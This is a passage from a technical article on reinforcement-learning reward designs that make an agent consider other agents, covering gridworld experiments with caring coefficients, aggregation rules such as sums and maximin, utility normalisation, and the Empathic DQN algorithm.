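In their 2021 preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest the worst-case form for avoiding rare disasters. This form ignores probabilities, so the robot makes the same effort for a one-in-a-million allergy as for a certain one. A single agent the robot can't help can also make the minimum the same for every choice, regardless of the effects on everyone else. Suppose the set includes a cook who wants an ingredient the house doesn't have, and whose value is −200 whatever the robot does. The minimum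 is then −200 for all three choices, and the robot leaves the residue because that saves it a step.

The decreases-only form gives the same answer as the expected form if the kitchen was clean when the robot arrived. Each cook's value starts at −5 and can't rise above that, so the cap has no effect. The two forms differ if somebody else had already left the residue there. Both cooks then start at −100, and the cap holds them there whatever the robot does, so the robot leaves the residue. With the expected or the worst-case form, the robot would clean it up, because doing so raises a value from −100 to −5. Those two forms therefore reward helping as well as avoiding harm, while the decreases-only form doesn't reward making anyone better off than they were at the start.

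The capped form doesn't rule out all harm. According to the preprint, the best policy may still cause damage and do just enough good to balance it. The balancing has to happen within one value function. For example, the robot could use up the cook's milk and preheat the oven to make up for it, provided the cook ends up needing the same number of steps as before. If each value function belongs to one person, a gain for one person can't cancel a loss for another, because the cap discards any gain above the starting value. The expected form has no cap, so the robot can trade one person's loss for another's gain.

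### Four kitchens

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the expected form by comparing three robots in their simulated kitchen. The first had no auxiliary reward. The second used the expected return of the next cook, with both weights set to 1. The third used an own-ability method based on the future-task reward. This method used the same formula with the robot's own value functions, as if the robot would return to do the next cook's task.

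The comparison covered four scenarios:

- Salad: the open-fridge case described earlier.
- Peanut: the robot's cooking contaminates the kitchen, and the next cook has an allergy, so the kitchen needs two steps of disinfecting instead of one step of cleaning.
- Salt: the next cook needs the salt shaker, which the robot can put back on the top shelf or lower down. The robot is tall and the next cook is shorter.
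- Cookies: the next cook wants to bake, and preheating the oven takes two steps, one to turn it on and one to wait. The robot doesn't need the oven itself.

The table gives step differences, which are how many more steps an agent took than it would have needed if it had started from the initial state and ignored everyone else. The first number in each cell is for the robot and the second is for the next cook. An ∞ means the cook could not complete the task, and a negative number means the cook saved steps.

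| Method | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Own-ability method | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Expected return of the next cook | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the robot and the cook have the same abilities, so the two auxiliary rewards lead to the same behaviour. The robot has as much reason to shut the fridge whether it expects to come back to it itself or expects someone else to use it.

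The own-ability method fails in Peanut because the robot has no allergy. Its own value is the same in a cleaned kitchen as in a disinfected one, and disinfecting takes an extra step, so it only cleans. The cook with the allergy is no better off than if the robot had done nothing. In Salt, the own-ability robot puts the shaker back, but it can reach both shelves and so has no reason to prefer the lower one. The shorter cook then needs one more step.

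In Cookies, both auxiliary rewards lead the robot to turn on the oven, which takes the robot one extra step and saves the cook two. This positive side effect shows that the expected form can reward help that nobody asked for.

The results are little evidence of how well the method would work outside these scenarios, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed to illustrate its properties. They also gave the acting agent the correct value function with certainty. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, an earlier workshop paper by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, explains that they first trained the other agents to do their tasks, then put the resulting value functions into the robot's reward. The robot in Peanut disinfected the kitchen because its reward already accounted for the allergy, and nobody tested whether a robot could have found out about it. In the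 workshop paper, they state that they did not address how to obtain a realistic distribution.

The own-ability method also ran without its reference state, the filter that Krakovna and colleagues added to stop their agent from interfering. Including the filter would probably change only the Cookies column. The filter would cap the robot's value with a warm oven at its value with a cold one, so the robot would no longer preheat. It wouldn't help in Peanut or Salt, because there the robot judges the kitchen by its own needs.

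The comparison favoured the own-ability method in one respect. Krakovna and colleagues' original reward gives equal probability to every state the agent might want to reach, whereas the own-ability robot in the kitchen knew which task the next cook had. That makes Peanut and Salt a fairly clean test of whether it matters whose abilities the robot considers. The experiments don't include relative reachability or attainable utility preservation, so they don't show how an impact penalty in the strict sense would have done.

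### Six agents and a doll

The differences between the three forms are clearest when the other agents want incompatible things. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues placed six agents around a gridworld, each with its own entry point. Every agent wants to enter alone, play with a doll and leave the way it came in, and it loses a point for each step. The acting agent goes first and affects the others only through where it leaves the doll. The researchers gave its own reward a weight of 1 and the auxiliary reward a weight of 10, and assigned equal probability to each agent's optimal value function.

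The best policy differed for each reward:

- With the expected form, the acting agent leaves the doll as close as possible to the majority.
- With the worst-case form, it leaves the doll where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest.
- With the decreases-only form, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.
- With the own-ability method, it leaves the doll at its own entry point, ready for its next visit.
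- With no auxiliary reward, it takes the doll away.

A made-up example shows why the three forms disagree. A corridor has squares numbered from 0 to 10, and four other agents enter at squares 0, 1, 2 and 10. The doll starts at square 8. Each agent must walk to the doll and back, so its value is minus twice its distance from the doll. The acting agent leaves through square 0, so it can drop the doll at any of the squares below without taking an extra step.

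| Doll left at | Average value | Lowest value | Average with each value capped at its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 8 (start) | −11.5 | −16 | −11.5 |
| Square 5 | −8.5 | −10 | −13 |
| Square 2 | −5.5 | −16 | −14.5 |

Under the expected form, the best place for the doll is square 2, close to the three agents on the left, but the agent at square 10 then has to walk 16 steps instead of 4. Under the worst-case form, the best place is square 5, where no agent has to walk more than 10 steps, although the agent at square 10 still walks more than it did before. Only the decreases-only form keeps the doll at square 8, because it counts that agent's loss in full and leaves out the other three agents' gains.

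By Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' definition, the expected form causes a negative side effect in the doll experiment, because moving the doll makes agent 6 worse off. Someone who wants the robot to do the most good overall may accept that. But leaving bystanders no worse off requires the decreases-only form, which gives up the other agents' larger gains.

The workshop paper describes the same placements with a weight of 5 instead of 10, so they don't depend on one exact setting. But they illustrate optimal behaviour in only a single layout, and neither paper reports how many steps each agent gained or lost.

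### When the future-task reward is a special case

If γ is 1, the future-task reward's per-step share of $1-\gamma$ is 0, so the whole bonus arrives at the end, just as the auxiliary reward does. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show that the unfiltered future-task reward is then identical to the expected form if

$$\alpha_1 = 1, \qquad \alpha_2 = \beta, \qquad P(V) = \sum_{i:\; V_i^* = V} F(i)$$

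The last condition is that the probability of a value function equals the total probability of the future tasks for which it is optimal.

The future-task reward is therefore a special case of the expected form, in which every value function in the set belongs to the acting agent, assumes optimal behaviour and comes from a task that gives 1 point for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. The expected form drops all three restrictions, so it can include a cook who is slow, makes mistakes or cares how long dinner takes. In a version with a separate caring coefficient for each agent, setting the coefficients of all other agents to zero also produces the future-task reward.

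The two rewards match exactly only without discounting, but Krakovna and colleagues define theirs for γ strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, their value function becomes the probability of ever reaching the goal, so a salt shaker one step away counts the same as one a hundred steps away. With γ below 1, distance matters, but the rewards differ because one is spread over several steps and the other is given all at once.

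In a deterministic environment, Krakovna and colleagues' filtered value is the smaller of the agent's values in its actual state and in the reference state. If the reference state is the initial state and the conditions above hold, this filtered value is the decreases-only form.

The decreases-only form measures decreases from the initial state, so it can bring back the incentive to interfere. In the sushi restaurant, suppose the set contains only a later customer who would like the dish on the belt. The dish was there at the start, so if the diner eats it, the later customer's value falls below its starting level and the robot loses reward. The robot can avoid this loss by taking the dish away from the diner.

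The robot would have a reason to leave the dish alone if the designer remembered to add the diner's value function to the set. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues left other reference states to future work. The problem is unlikely to appear in the kitchen or doll examples, because the other agents don't act until the acting agent has finished.

### The incentive never to finish

Giving the auxiliary reward only at the end creates a new problem. The other agents' values are usually negative, because each step they take carries a penalty. The acting agent therefore takes a loss when it finishes, and it can avoid that loss by never finishing.

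With a discount factor of 0.9, the cook from the earlier example has a value of about −3.44 when the kitchen is in perfect order. Suppose the robot is one step from finishing and its own reward has a weight of 1.

- If it finishes now, its total is −1 − 0.9 × 3.44 × $\alpha_2$, or about −1 − 3.1$\alpha_2$.
- If it stays forever and loses a point at each step, its total is −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10.

Finishing gives the robot about −4.1 when $\alpha_2$ is 1, so it leaves, and about −16.5 when $\alpha_2$ is 5, so it stays. The switch comes when $\alpha_2$ is about 2.9. The robot has done nothing wrong, and the −3.44 is only the ordinary effort of cooking dinner. Yet if $\alpha_2$ is high enough, the robot will keep the cook out of the kitchen forever, because its reward doesn't include the cook's waiting.

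Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under the expected form finishes with probability 1 if γ is 1, the task reward is negative at every step, and some policy is certain to finish from every state. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy had some chance of never finishing. It would then lose points forever with that probability, and without discounting, its expected total would be minus infinity. A policy that is sure to finish has a finite expected total, since it loses points over a finite number of steps on average and then takes one finite loss. It scores higher, so the first policy can't have been optimal.

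The argument relies only on the reward added at the end being finite, so it also works for the worst-case and decreases-only forms. But it requires the acting agent to be penalized for its own steps. If $\alpha_1$ is 0, the agent ignores its task reward and waiting carries no penalty, so it would never finish as long as the other agents' values were negative.

The proof follows a theorem by Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, about agents that have to reach a goal state. They also describe where such guarantees fail. With only negative rewards and γ below 1, an agent may prefer a small penalty at every step forever to a large one now, as the robot in the kitchen does. The same can happen without discounting if the horizon is finite. For example, if a designer ends every episode after 50 steps, the robot loses at most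 50 points by waiting, which is less than a final loss of 100. Positive rewards can also be a problem, because an agent may keep collecting them instead of finishing.

The conditions hold in the kitchen experiments, where γ was 1 and each action lost the agent a point, but not for a robot that earns a point for each dish it washes. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues restate the method for agents that serve people with differing values and repeat the warning about agents that avoid finishing.

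Spreading the bonus over every step would remove much of the problem. Under the future-task reward, an agent that stays in a state forever receives $1-\gamma$ of the bonus at each step. The discounted sum of these amounts equals the bonus for finishing there, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. Another possible fix, for the decreases-only form, is to subtract the starting value $V(s_0)$ from each term. This would leave the ranking of final states unchanged, and finishing would carry no penalty when nobody is worse off. A robot that had already done permanent damage would still have a reason to delay finishing.

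### When everyone acts at the same time

Most people don't wait outside until a robot has finished. The 2021 preprint includes a version in which all the agents act at the same time:

$$r_{sim}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r_j^{(i)}(s,a,s')$$

Here $r_j^{(i)}$ is one of the reward functions that agent *i* might have, and $P(r_{ij})$ is its probability. The acting agent receives a weighted share of the other agents' expected reward at each step, instead of an estimate of their future returns at the end. The designer therefore has to supply reward functions rather than value functions. The other agents still follow fixed policies.

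This version deals with some of the earlier difficulties. A cook waiting for the kitchen loses a point at every step, and the robot's reward now includes each loss as it happens, so the robot can no longer escape the loss by working forever. In the sushi restaurant, the diner's pleasure in eating is added to the robot's reward when the diner eats, so the robot loses that reward if it takes the dish away. This requires no reference state. The same formula also covers cases where the others act afterwards, if the acting agent keeps receiving reward until everyone has finished.

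Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this version in a gridworld workshop where two agents must each make a box and leave. Each agent needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. The second agent follows a fixed routine: it gets the key first if it's available, and otherwise collects the other items and waits near the exit for the first agent to return the key. If it never gets the key, it can't finish, and its total is about 100 points lower.

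| Weight on the second agent | Acting agent's total | Second agent's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the acting agent leaves with the key. If it returns the key, it loses one point and the second agent gains 90, so it does this once the weight exceeds 1/90. At weights above 1, it lets the second agent use the key first. By waiting, it loses eight points and the second agent gains eight, so the sum stays the same.

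Having two agents made the problem considerably larger, because the acting agent must keep track of both agents' positions and everything they are carrying. To limit this, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues removed the option of fetching extra wood or an extra hammer for the other agent. The 2022 conference paper omits the version in which the agents act simultaneously. In the preprint, the researchers acknowledge that agents in the real world don't generally act one after another, but they give an example that comes close, a household robot that runs while the residents are away.

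## How much weight each agent receives

The caring coefficients determine how much extra work the robot will do to save another agent work. If the robot's own coefficient is 1 and the next cook's is 5, the robot will take up to five extra steps to save the cook one. Only the ratio affects what the robot does, because doubling both coefficients doubles every total and leaves their order unchanged.

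So far, a single coefficient $\alpha_2$ has usually covered everybody else at once. To treat people differently, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give each agent *i* its own coefficient $\alpha_i$ and its own set of possible value functions. When the acting agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives

$$\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V_j^{(i)}(s')$$

The inner sum is agent *i*'s expected return, averaged over the value functions it might have. An agent with a coefficient of 0 has no influence on the acting agent. If the acting agent's own coefficient is 0, it will do any amount of work for the slightest benefit to another agent.

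Other researchers use the same weighted sum under different names. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) takes it from social psychology, where it is called social value orientation. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) weights the agent's own objective by 1 − λ and the other's by λ, so a λ of 0.5 corresponds to a caring coefficient of 1. These weights stay fixed while the agent acts, but some methods let them change with the situation.

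### Too little care and too much

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also used Craft-World, the workshop with one key, for an experiment in which the agents take turns. The first agent can store the key in either of two places or leave with it, and this time it can also bring extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second agent. Each step loses a point and, in the 2021 preprint, leaving extra wood loses a further 12. The researchers raised the weight on the second agent from 0 to 7 in increments of 0.01 and trained the first agent from scratch at each value.

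As when the agents act at the same time, the first agent leaves with the key if the weight is 0 and returns it if the weight is small but positive. Returning the key takes little or no extra effort and helps the second agent a great deal. If the weight is large, the first agent carries materials to the factory and leaves the key near the entrance. This saves the second agent only a little work, and the average reward of the two falls.

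The fall follows from the formula. Without discounting, an agent that gives both totals a weight of 1 maximises their sum, so no other weight can produce a higher sum. If the weight on the other agent's total is above 1, the agent accepts trades in which it loses more than the other gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first agent loses 15 points by delivering the wood and saves the second agent 5. The first agent will deliver it once the weight exceeds 3, leaving the pair 10 points worse off.

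The preprint also reports that, as the weight rises, the acting agent's total never goes up and the other's never goes down. For a weighted sum, this is a theorem. Let (*x*, *y*) be the two totals under the best policy at weight α, and (*x′*, *y′*) the totals at a higher weight α′. Each policy is best at its own weight, so

$$x + \alpha y \ge x' + \alpha y' \quad\text{and}\quad x' + \alpha' y' \ge x + \alpha' y$$

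Adding the inequalities gives $(\alpha' - \alpha)(y' - y) \ge 0$, so *y′* is at least *y*. The first inequality then implies that *x′* is at most *x*.

Researchers who train several agents together have looked for the smallest weight on others' rewards that is enough for cooperation. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), each of *n* agents keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. With two agents, a share of 0.9 corresponds to a caring coefficient of 1/9, because each agent weights the other's reward by 0.1 and its own by 0.9. *SocialJax* (2025) gives two reasons against sharing everything: a learner finds it harder to tell which of its actions earned the reward, and it can benefit from the others' efforts without contributing.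 The second agent in Craft-World can't become lazy because its policy is fixed, but a roommate who finds wood already there every evening might well stop fetching it.

### Alice's garden

In another of their gridworlds, the coefficients differ between agents. Three agents walk one after another from the same starting point to an exit, and each loses a point per step. One is the acting agent, and Alamdari and colleagues call the other two Alice and Bob in their 2024 retelling. Alice has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The acting agent loses 50 points if it fences off the garden. Its own coefficient and Bob's are both 1.

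| Alice's coefficient | What the acting agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Walks through the garden |
| 1 | Walks around it |
| 10 | Builds the fence, so Bob has to walk around too |

The published results cover only these three settings, but the switching point can be estimated from the penalties. The arithmetic here is a reconstruction and doesn't come from the papers. Suppose that Alice's coefficient is *w* and that Bob will cut through the garden unless there is a fence. Ignoring detours, the fence saves Alice 20 points, which the agent counts as 20*w*, and loses the agent 50. Building is therefore worthwhile once *w* exceeds 2.5. At a weight of 1, the agent would lose 50 to gain 20, so it doesn't build. At a weight of 10, it would lose 50 to gain 200, so it does.

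Including the detour raises the threshold by at most 1. If walking around takes *d* extra steps, the fence is worthwhile when 20*w* is greater than 50 + *d*. The agent already walks around at a weight of 1, so *d* can't be more than 20, and the threshold lies between 2.5 and 3.5.

In unweighted points, the fence does more harm than good, since it saves Alice 20 and loses the others more than 50. It also leaves Bob worse off, so it is a negative side effect on him. With equal weights, it would take more trespassers to justify the fence, though three would be enough if detours are ignored. An impact penalty would count the fence as one more change to the world, and the penalty has no coefficient that a designer could raise for Alice alone.

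### The sum and the worst-off agent

Separate expected returns also let the designer replace the sum with the return of whoever is worst off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues write this bonus in the preprint as

$$\gamma \min_i\, \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V_j^{(i)}(s')$$

The idea comes from the maximin principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which judges a society by its worst-off member. The worst-case form described earlier takes the minimum over every value function with any probability, whereas this version averages over each person's possible value functions before comparing people. A one-in-a-million chance that someone has an allergy therefore has little effect on the result.

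Suppose a robot has time for only one of two chores before it leaves, and both would take it the same effort. Ana and Ben will use the kitchen next, and each has a coefficient of 1.

| Chore | Ana's return | Ben's return | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −14 | −20 | −34 | −20 |
| Ana's | −2 | −20 | −22 | −20 |
| Ben's | −14 | −15 | −29 | −15 |

If the robot maximizes the sum of the gains, it does Ana's chore, because she gains 12 and Ben would gain only 5. Under the worst-off rule, it does Ben's chore instead, and doing Ana's is worth no more than doing nothing.

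Alamdari and colleagues also suggest the *generalised Gini* rule, which gives larger weights to people with lower returns. If the lower return here has weight *w* and the higher one has weight 1, the robot does Ben's chore once *w* exceeds 2.4. Setting *w* to 1 gives the plain sum, and a very large *w* approaches the worst-off rule. Economists also use inequity aversion, which *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes as a penalty with separate weights for being behind others and being ahead of them.

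When the robot tries to raise the lowest weighted return, increasing a person's coefficient can make the robot stop protecting them. If Ana expects a return of +4 and Ben +10, and both have a coefficient of 1, the robot protects Ana because her return is lower. Raising her coefficient to 3 turns her 4 into 12, so Ben's 10 is now the lowest and the robot works for him instead. If returns are negative, increasing a person's coefficient lowers their weighted return, which makes the robot more likely to protect them, as a designer would expect.

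The classic argument for summing utilities is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles, and the group's, follow the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that the group treats everyone alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, the group must rank gambles by the sum of its members' utilities.

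The worst-off rule doesn't fit those conditions. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two roommates gets the only working hob, and the other loses 10 points. If the toss happens just before the robot finishes, the lowest return is −10 whichever way the coin lands. If it happens just afterwards, each roommate expects −5, so the lowest expected return is −5. The robot scores five points higher by delaying the toss, although the roommates face the same odds. The roommates' returns sum to −10 in both cases.

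Someone who cares about inequality can reject Harsanyi's conditions, and the theorem gives them no reason to accept those conditions. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates the statistical problem of learning what each party wants from the choice of how to combine the results, and calls equal weighting "a modeling and normative choice."

### Points on different scales

Ana's chore had the higher sum because choosing it over Ben's gains Ana 12 points and loses Ben 5. This comparison assumes that Ana's points and Ben's are worth the same. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that multiplying one agent's reward by a positive number can change the best joint policy but doesn't change that agent's own best policy. If someone triples all of Ben's rewards, his returns in the table become −60 and −45. The sums are then −62 for Ana's chore and −59 for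 Ben's, so the robot switches to Ben's. Ben behaves the same as before, so the robot can't learn which scale is right by watching him.

The worst-off rule also depends on where each person's scale starts. Subtracting 10 from all of Ana's returns lowers every sum by 10, so a robot that maximizes the sum makes the same choice. But Ana's −14 becomes −24, so she replaces Ben as the worst-off person, and a robot following the worst-off rule does her chore instead of his. *MPO* (2025), which combines different people's preferences in training language models, describes putting rewards on a common scale as particularly crucial under this kind of rule.

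Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the caring coefficients might correct for it, though they expect appropriate values to be hard to find. Each coefficient would then both convert one person's points into another's and set whose interests come first. Someone inspecting a coefficient of 3 couldn't tell whether it corrected Ben's scale or favoured Ben. Craft-World avoids this difficulty because each agent loses one point per step.

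One remedy is to use only each person's ranking of the possible policies. In *Policy Aggregation*, a policy's score for a person is the share of all possible policies that the person likes no more than that policy. The *Borda* rule picks the policy with the highest total score across people. The *max-quantile* rule picks the policy whose lowest score for any person is highest. There is always a policy that scores at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone.

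Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at each step to prevent accidents. Each agent cares about particular warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor. They rescaled each agent's returns to run from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. The table gives the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, and the geometric mean, which falls towards 0 if any agent gets almost nothing.

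| Rule | Gini, 5 agents with one warehouse each | Geometric mean | Gini, 10 agents with random sets of warehouses | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Summing gave one agent almost no weight. However, the scoring favoured the ranking rules because it treated the random factors as noise. If an agent with large penalties really had more to lose, a policy that gave it priority would look unfair on this measure. Rankings also leave out strength of preference, so someone with a dangerous allergy gets no more weight than someone who likes a tidy shelf.

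### Ways to put people on one scale

The other remedy keeps the numbers but rescales them. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several ways of doing this. The paper focuses on moral theories that disagree about what matters, but its arguments are also meant to apply to comparisons between people.

The best-known proposal is the *zero-one rule*, which assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that no other method can compare people if utility only measures how strongly they prefer things. The economist Amartya Sen responded to the claim that the rule is fair by pointing out that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the sum of all the utilities. The paper rejects Sen's alternative because it gives unequal influence to two people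 whose preferences are mirror images.

The paper objects that the zero-one rule sets each agent's scale using only their best and worst outcomes. Suppose Ana cares only about the window and loses 1 point if it's open, while Ben loses 10 for a spoiled dinner and 1,000 if the kitchen burns down. After rescaling, an open window is as bad for Ana as a fire is for Ben, and a spoiled dinner is only a hundredth as bad. The robot would let 99 of Ben's dinners spoil to shut Ana's window once.

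*Variance normalisation*, which the paper tentatively prefers, rescales everyone's utilities to have the same standard deviation. Suppose the window is open in half of all outcomes, while there is a fire in 1%, a spoiled dinner in 49% and neither in the rest. The standard deviation is then 0.5 for Ana and about 99 for Ben, so an open window counts as much as about 20 spoiled dinners instead of 100. This is an improvement, but most people still wouldn't want the robot to make that trade-off.

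The result is still strange because the paper's standard is "equal say", meaning equal influence over decisions. Ana uses all her influence on the window because she has nothing else to use it on. Equal influence is attractive when one person's preferences are so strong that they would otherwise override everyone else's, but less so if those preferences reflect greater suffering. The paper leaves open whether normalisation is meant to measure how people's utilities really compare, to treat people fairly despite real differences, or to reach a workable compromise when there is no fact about how their utilities compare.

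A designer also has to choose which outcomes to rescale over. Rescaling separately for each decision is easier, but the robot's choices can form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks three options A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and a third roommate ranks them C, A, B. With only two options, the zero-one rule gives one point to each person's favourite, so the robot follows the majority. It chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Rescaling once across all the decisions that might come up avoids this, and it allows some decisions to matter more to one person than to another. But the designer has to estimate how likely every outcome is, including outcomes that this robot may never bring about.

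### Favouritism and deliberate harm

Unequal coefficients can be used for fairness, as in the generalised Gini rule, or for favouritism. If Alice's coefficient is 10 and Bob's is 1, the robot will make Bob lose up to ten points to save Alice one. A landlord could assign a high coefficient to the tenants who pay most, and the robot would then favour them in every choice it made. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that the method can make unfair decisions systematic as easily as fair ones.

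A negative coefficient rewards the agent for making somebody worse off. If Alice's were −1, trampling her flowers would earn the agent 20 points, and it would go up to 19 steps out of its way to do so. *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026) has a similar parameter for how people and machines move around each other, and negative values produce the opposite of considerate behaviour. Negative coefficients also have harmless uses. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention a deer that eats the vegetables, and an agent might put up a fence to keep it out.

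The same harm can come from a mistake. If a designer records the cook's value as the number of steps the cook needs and forgets the minus sign, a positive coefficient will reward the robot for making dinner take longer. The preprint suggests testing the trained policy in simulation, with variations in the environment, before anyone relies on it. A sign error in an impact penalty would also be dangerous, since it would reward the agent for disruption, but the disruption wouldn't be aimed at a particular person.

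## Judging others by the agent's own rewards

A caring coefficient multiplies an estimate of how well another person fares. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues supplied this estimate themselves in their experiments, but a robot that arrives in a new house has no such estimate for the people who live there. It can instead use its own rewards to work out what it would receive in their place. Nobody has to tell the robot what the residents want, but the estimate is only right if they want roughly what the robot wants.

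### Swapping places

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* describes an algorithm of this kind, Empathic DQN. A DQN, or deep Q-network, is a neural network that estimates Q-values from experience. The robot trains two of them. The first, $Q$, learns from the robot's own rewards, as in ordinary Q-learning. The second, $Q_{emp}$, also takes the other agent into account, and the robot uses it to choose actions. Apart from occasional random exploration, each step goes as follows:

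1. The robot takes the action with the highest $Q_{emp}$ and observes its reward *r* and the next state *s′*.
2. It moves its estimate of $Q$ towards $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$.
3. It constructs an imagined state $s'_{emp}$, in which it and the other agent have switched places.
4. It takes the highest Q-value in the imagined state as an estimate of the other agent's prospects.
5. It moves its estimate of $Q_{emp}$ towards a weighted average of the two:

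$$y_{emp} = \beta\, y + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_{emp}, a')$$

Here β is a fixed weight called selfishness. When β is 1, the robot is an ordinary Q-learner, and when β is 0, it considers only the other agent. For values in between, the ratio (1 − β)/β acts as the caring coefficient, so a β of 0.5 gives a coefficient of 1 and a β of 0.25 gives a coefficient of 3.

Attainable utility preservation also uses the agent's own value functions, but it evaluates them from the agent's own situation, so it largely misses the harm when a robot leaves with the only key. If the robot imagines swapping places with its roommate, it is outside a locked door while somebody else holds the key. This reveals the harm only if the swap exchanges what the two are carrying as well as their positions, and if the robot has learned the value of being locked out.

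The estimate has built-in errors even when the two agents want the same things. Step 4 assumes that the other agent will take the best action according to the robot's own Q-values, so the robot overestimates how well a toddler can avoid stairs. The robot also learned $Q$ while sharing its environment with the other agent. If that agent is a cat, the imagined state has a wandering cat where the robot really stands, so the estimate reflects the danger from a cat rather than from a robot doing its task.

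### A cat and nine batteries

In the first of two gridworld experiments, a robot shares a room with a cat that walks at random. The robot earns 1 point for every step it stays in working order, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right injures the other. The episode ends if the robot is injured, while an injured cat leaves the room.

The cat is the only danger in the room, so a selfish robot benefits from getting rid of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running into the cat raises the robot's own value from 9.5 to 10 and lowers the value it would have in the cat's place from 9 to 0. Ignoring the discount on the second term, the robot leaves the cat alone if 0.5β is less than 9(1 − β), which is true for any selfishness β below about 0.95.

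Bussmann and colleagues ran each setting five times and found that the less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. These robots also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps, because the cat was still there to hurt them, but they eventually found ways to survive without harming it. A DQN that lost 100 points for each injury to the cat also did less harm. However, a designer had to anticipate harm to the cat to set that penalty, whereas the empathic robot relied on its own experience of injury.

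The second experiment has a robot, a human who moves at random, and nine batteries. The first battery an agent collects is worth 1 point to it, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. If the robot takes seven batteries and leaves two, it earns 4.9 points and the human can earn 1.9. If it takes five and leaves four, it earns 4.0 and the human can earn 3.4, so the total rises from 6.8 to 7.4. The researchers measured fairness as twice the lower total divided by the sum of both, which gives 0.56 for the first division and 0.92 for the second.

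Less selfish robots collected fewer batteries. Equality was highest at a selfishness of 0.5, while a robot at 1.0 took many batteries and one at 0.25 took fewer than the human. Some of the robot's restraint was probably wasted, because it left batteries as though the human would collect them efficiently, but the human wandered at random.

Both experiments are designed so that the central assumption holds. The same collisions harm the cat and the robot, and the human values batteries on the same scale as the robot. The robot also had hand-written code for constructing the swapped state, which gave it the cat's position even when the cat was outside its 5-by-5 field of view. The algorithm considers only one other agent. For several agents, Bussmann and colleagues suggest averaging the estimates or taking the lowest, which would raise the same questions about sums and worst-off agents as before.

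### Learning a model of one's own reward

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026) replaces the imagined swap with a record of what happened to the other agents. Several agents learn at once. During training, each agent receives the others' observations and actions but not their rewards. It fits a model $f_i$ that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the same model to another agent *j*:

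$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j)$$

If agent *i* has learned that eating an apple gives it 1 point, it credits *j* with 1 point whenever *j* eats an apple. This requires no swap because every observation is already centred on the agent that makes it.

An agent that spends all its time cleaning stops receiving rewards for eating apples, and its model would soon lose the ability to recognise when another agent gets that reward. Each agent therefore keeps up to 2,048 of its own rewarded experiences and continues to train the model on them.

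A single reward says little about who is doing well, so agent *i* keeps a running total $x_{ij}$ of its estimates for each agent, in which older rewards count for less. Its total for itself, $x_{ii}$, uses its actual rewards. The totals then enter one of three social terms, where *N* is the number of agents:

- *Benevolence*, which the researchers call empathetic influence, is the average of the other agents' totals times a weight α.
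- *Social value orientation* is $\alpha(\cos\phi\; x_{ii} + \sin\phi\; \bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is that same average. At an angle φ of 0 only the agent's own total counts, and at 45 degrees both count equally.
- *Inequity aversion* penalises differences:

$$-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(0,\, x_{ij}-x_{ii}) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(0,\, x_{ii}-x_{ij})$$

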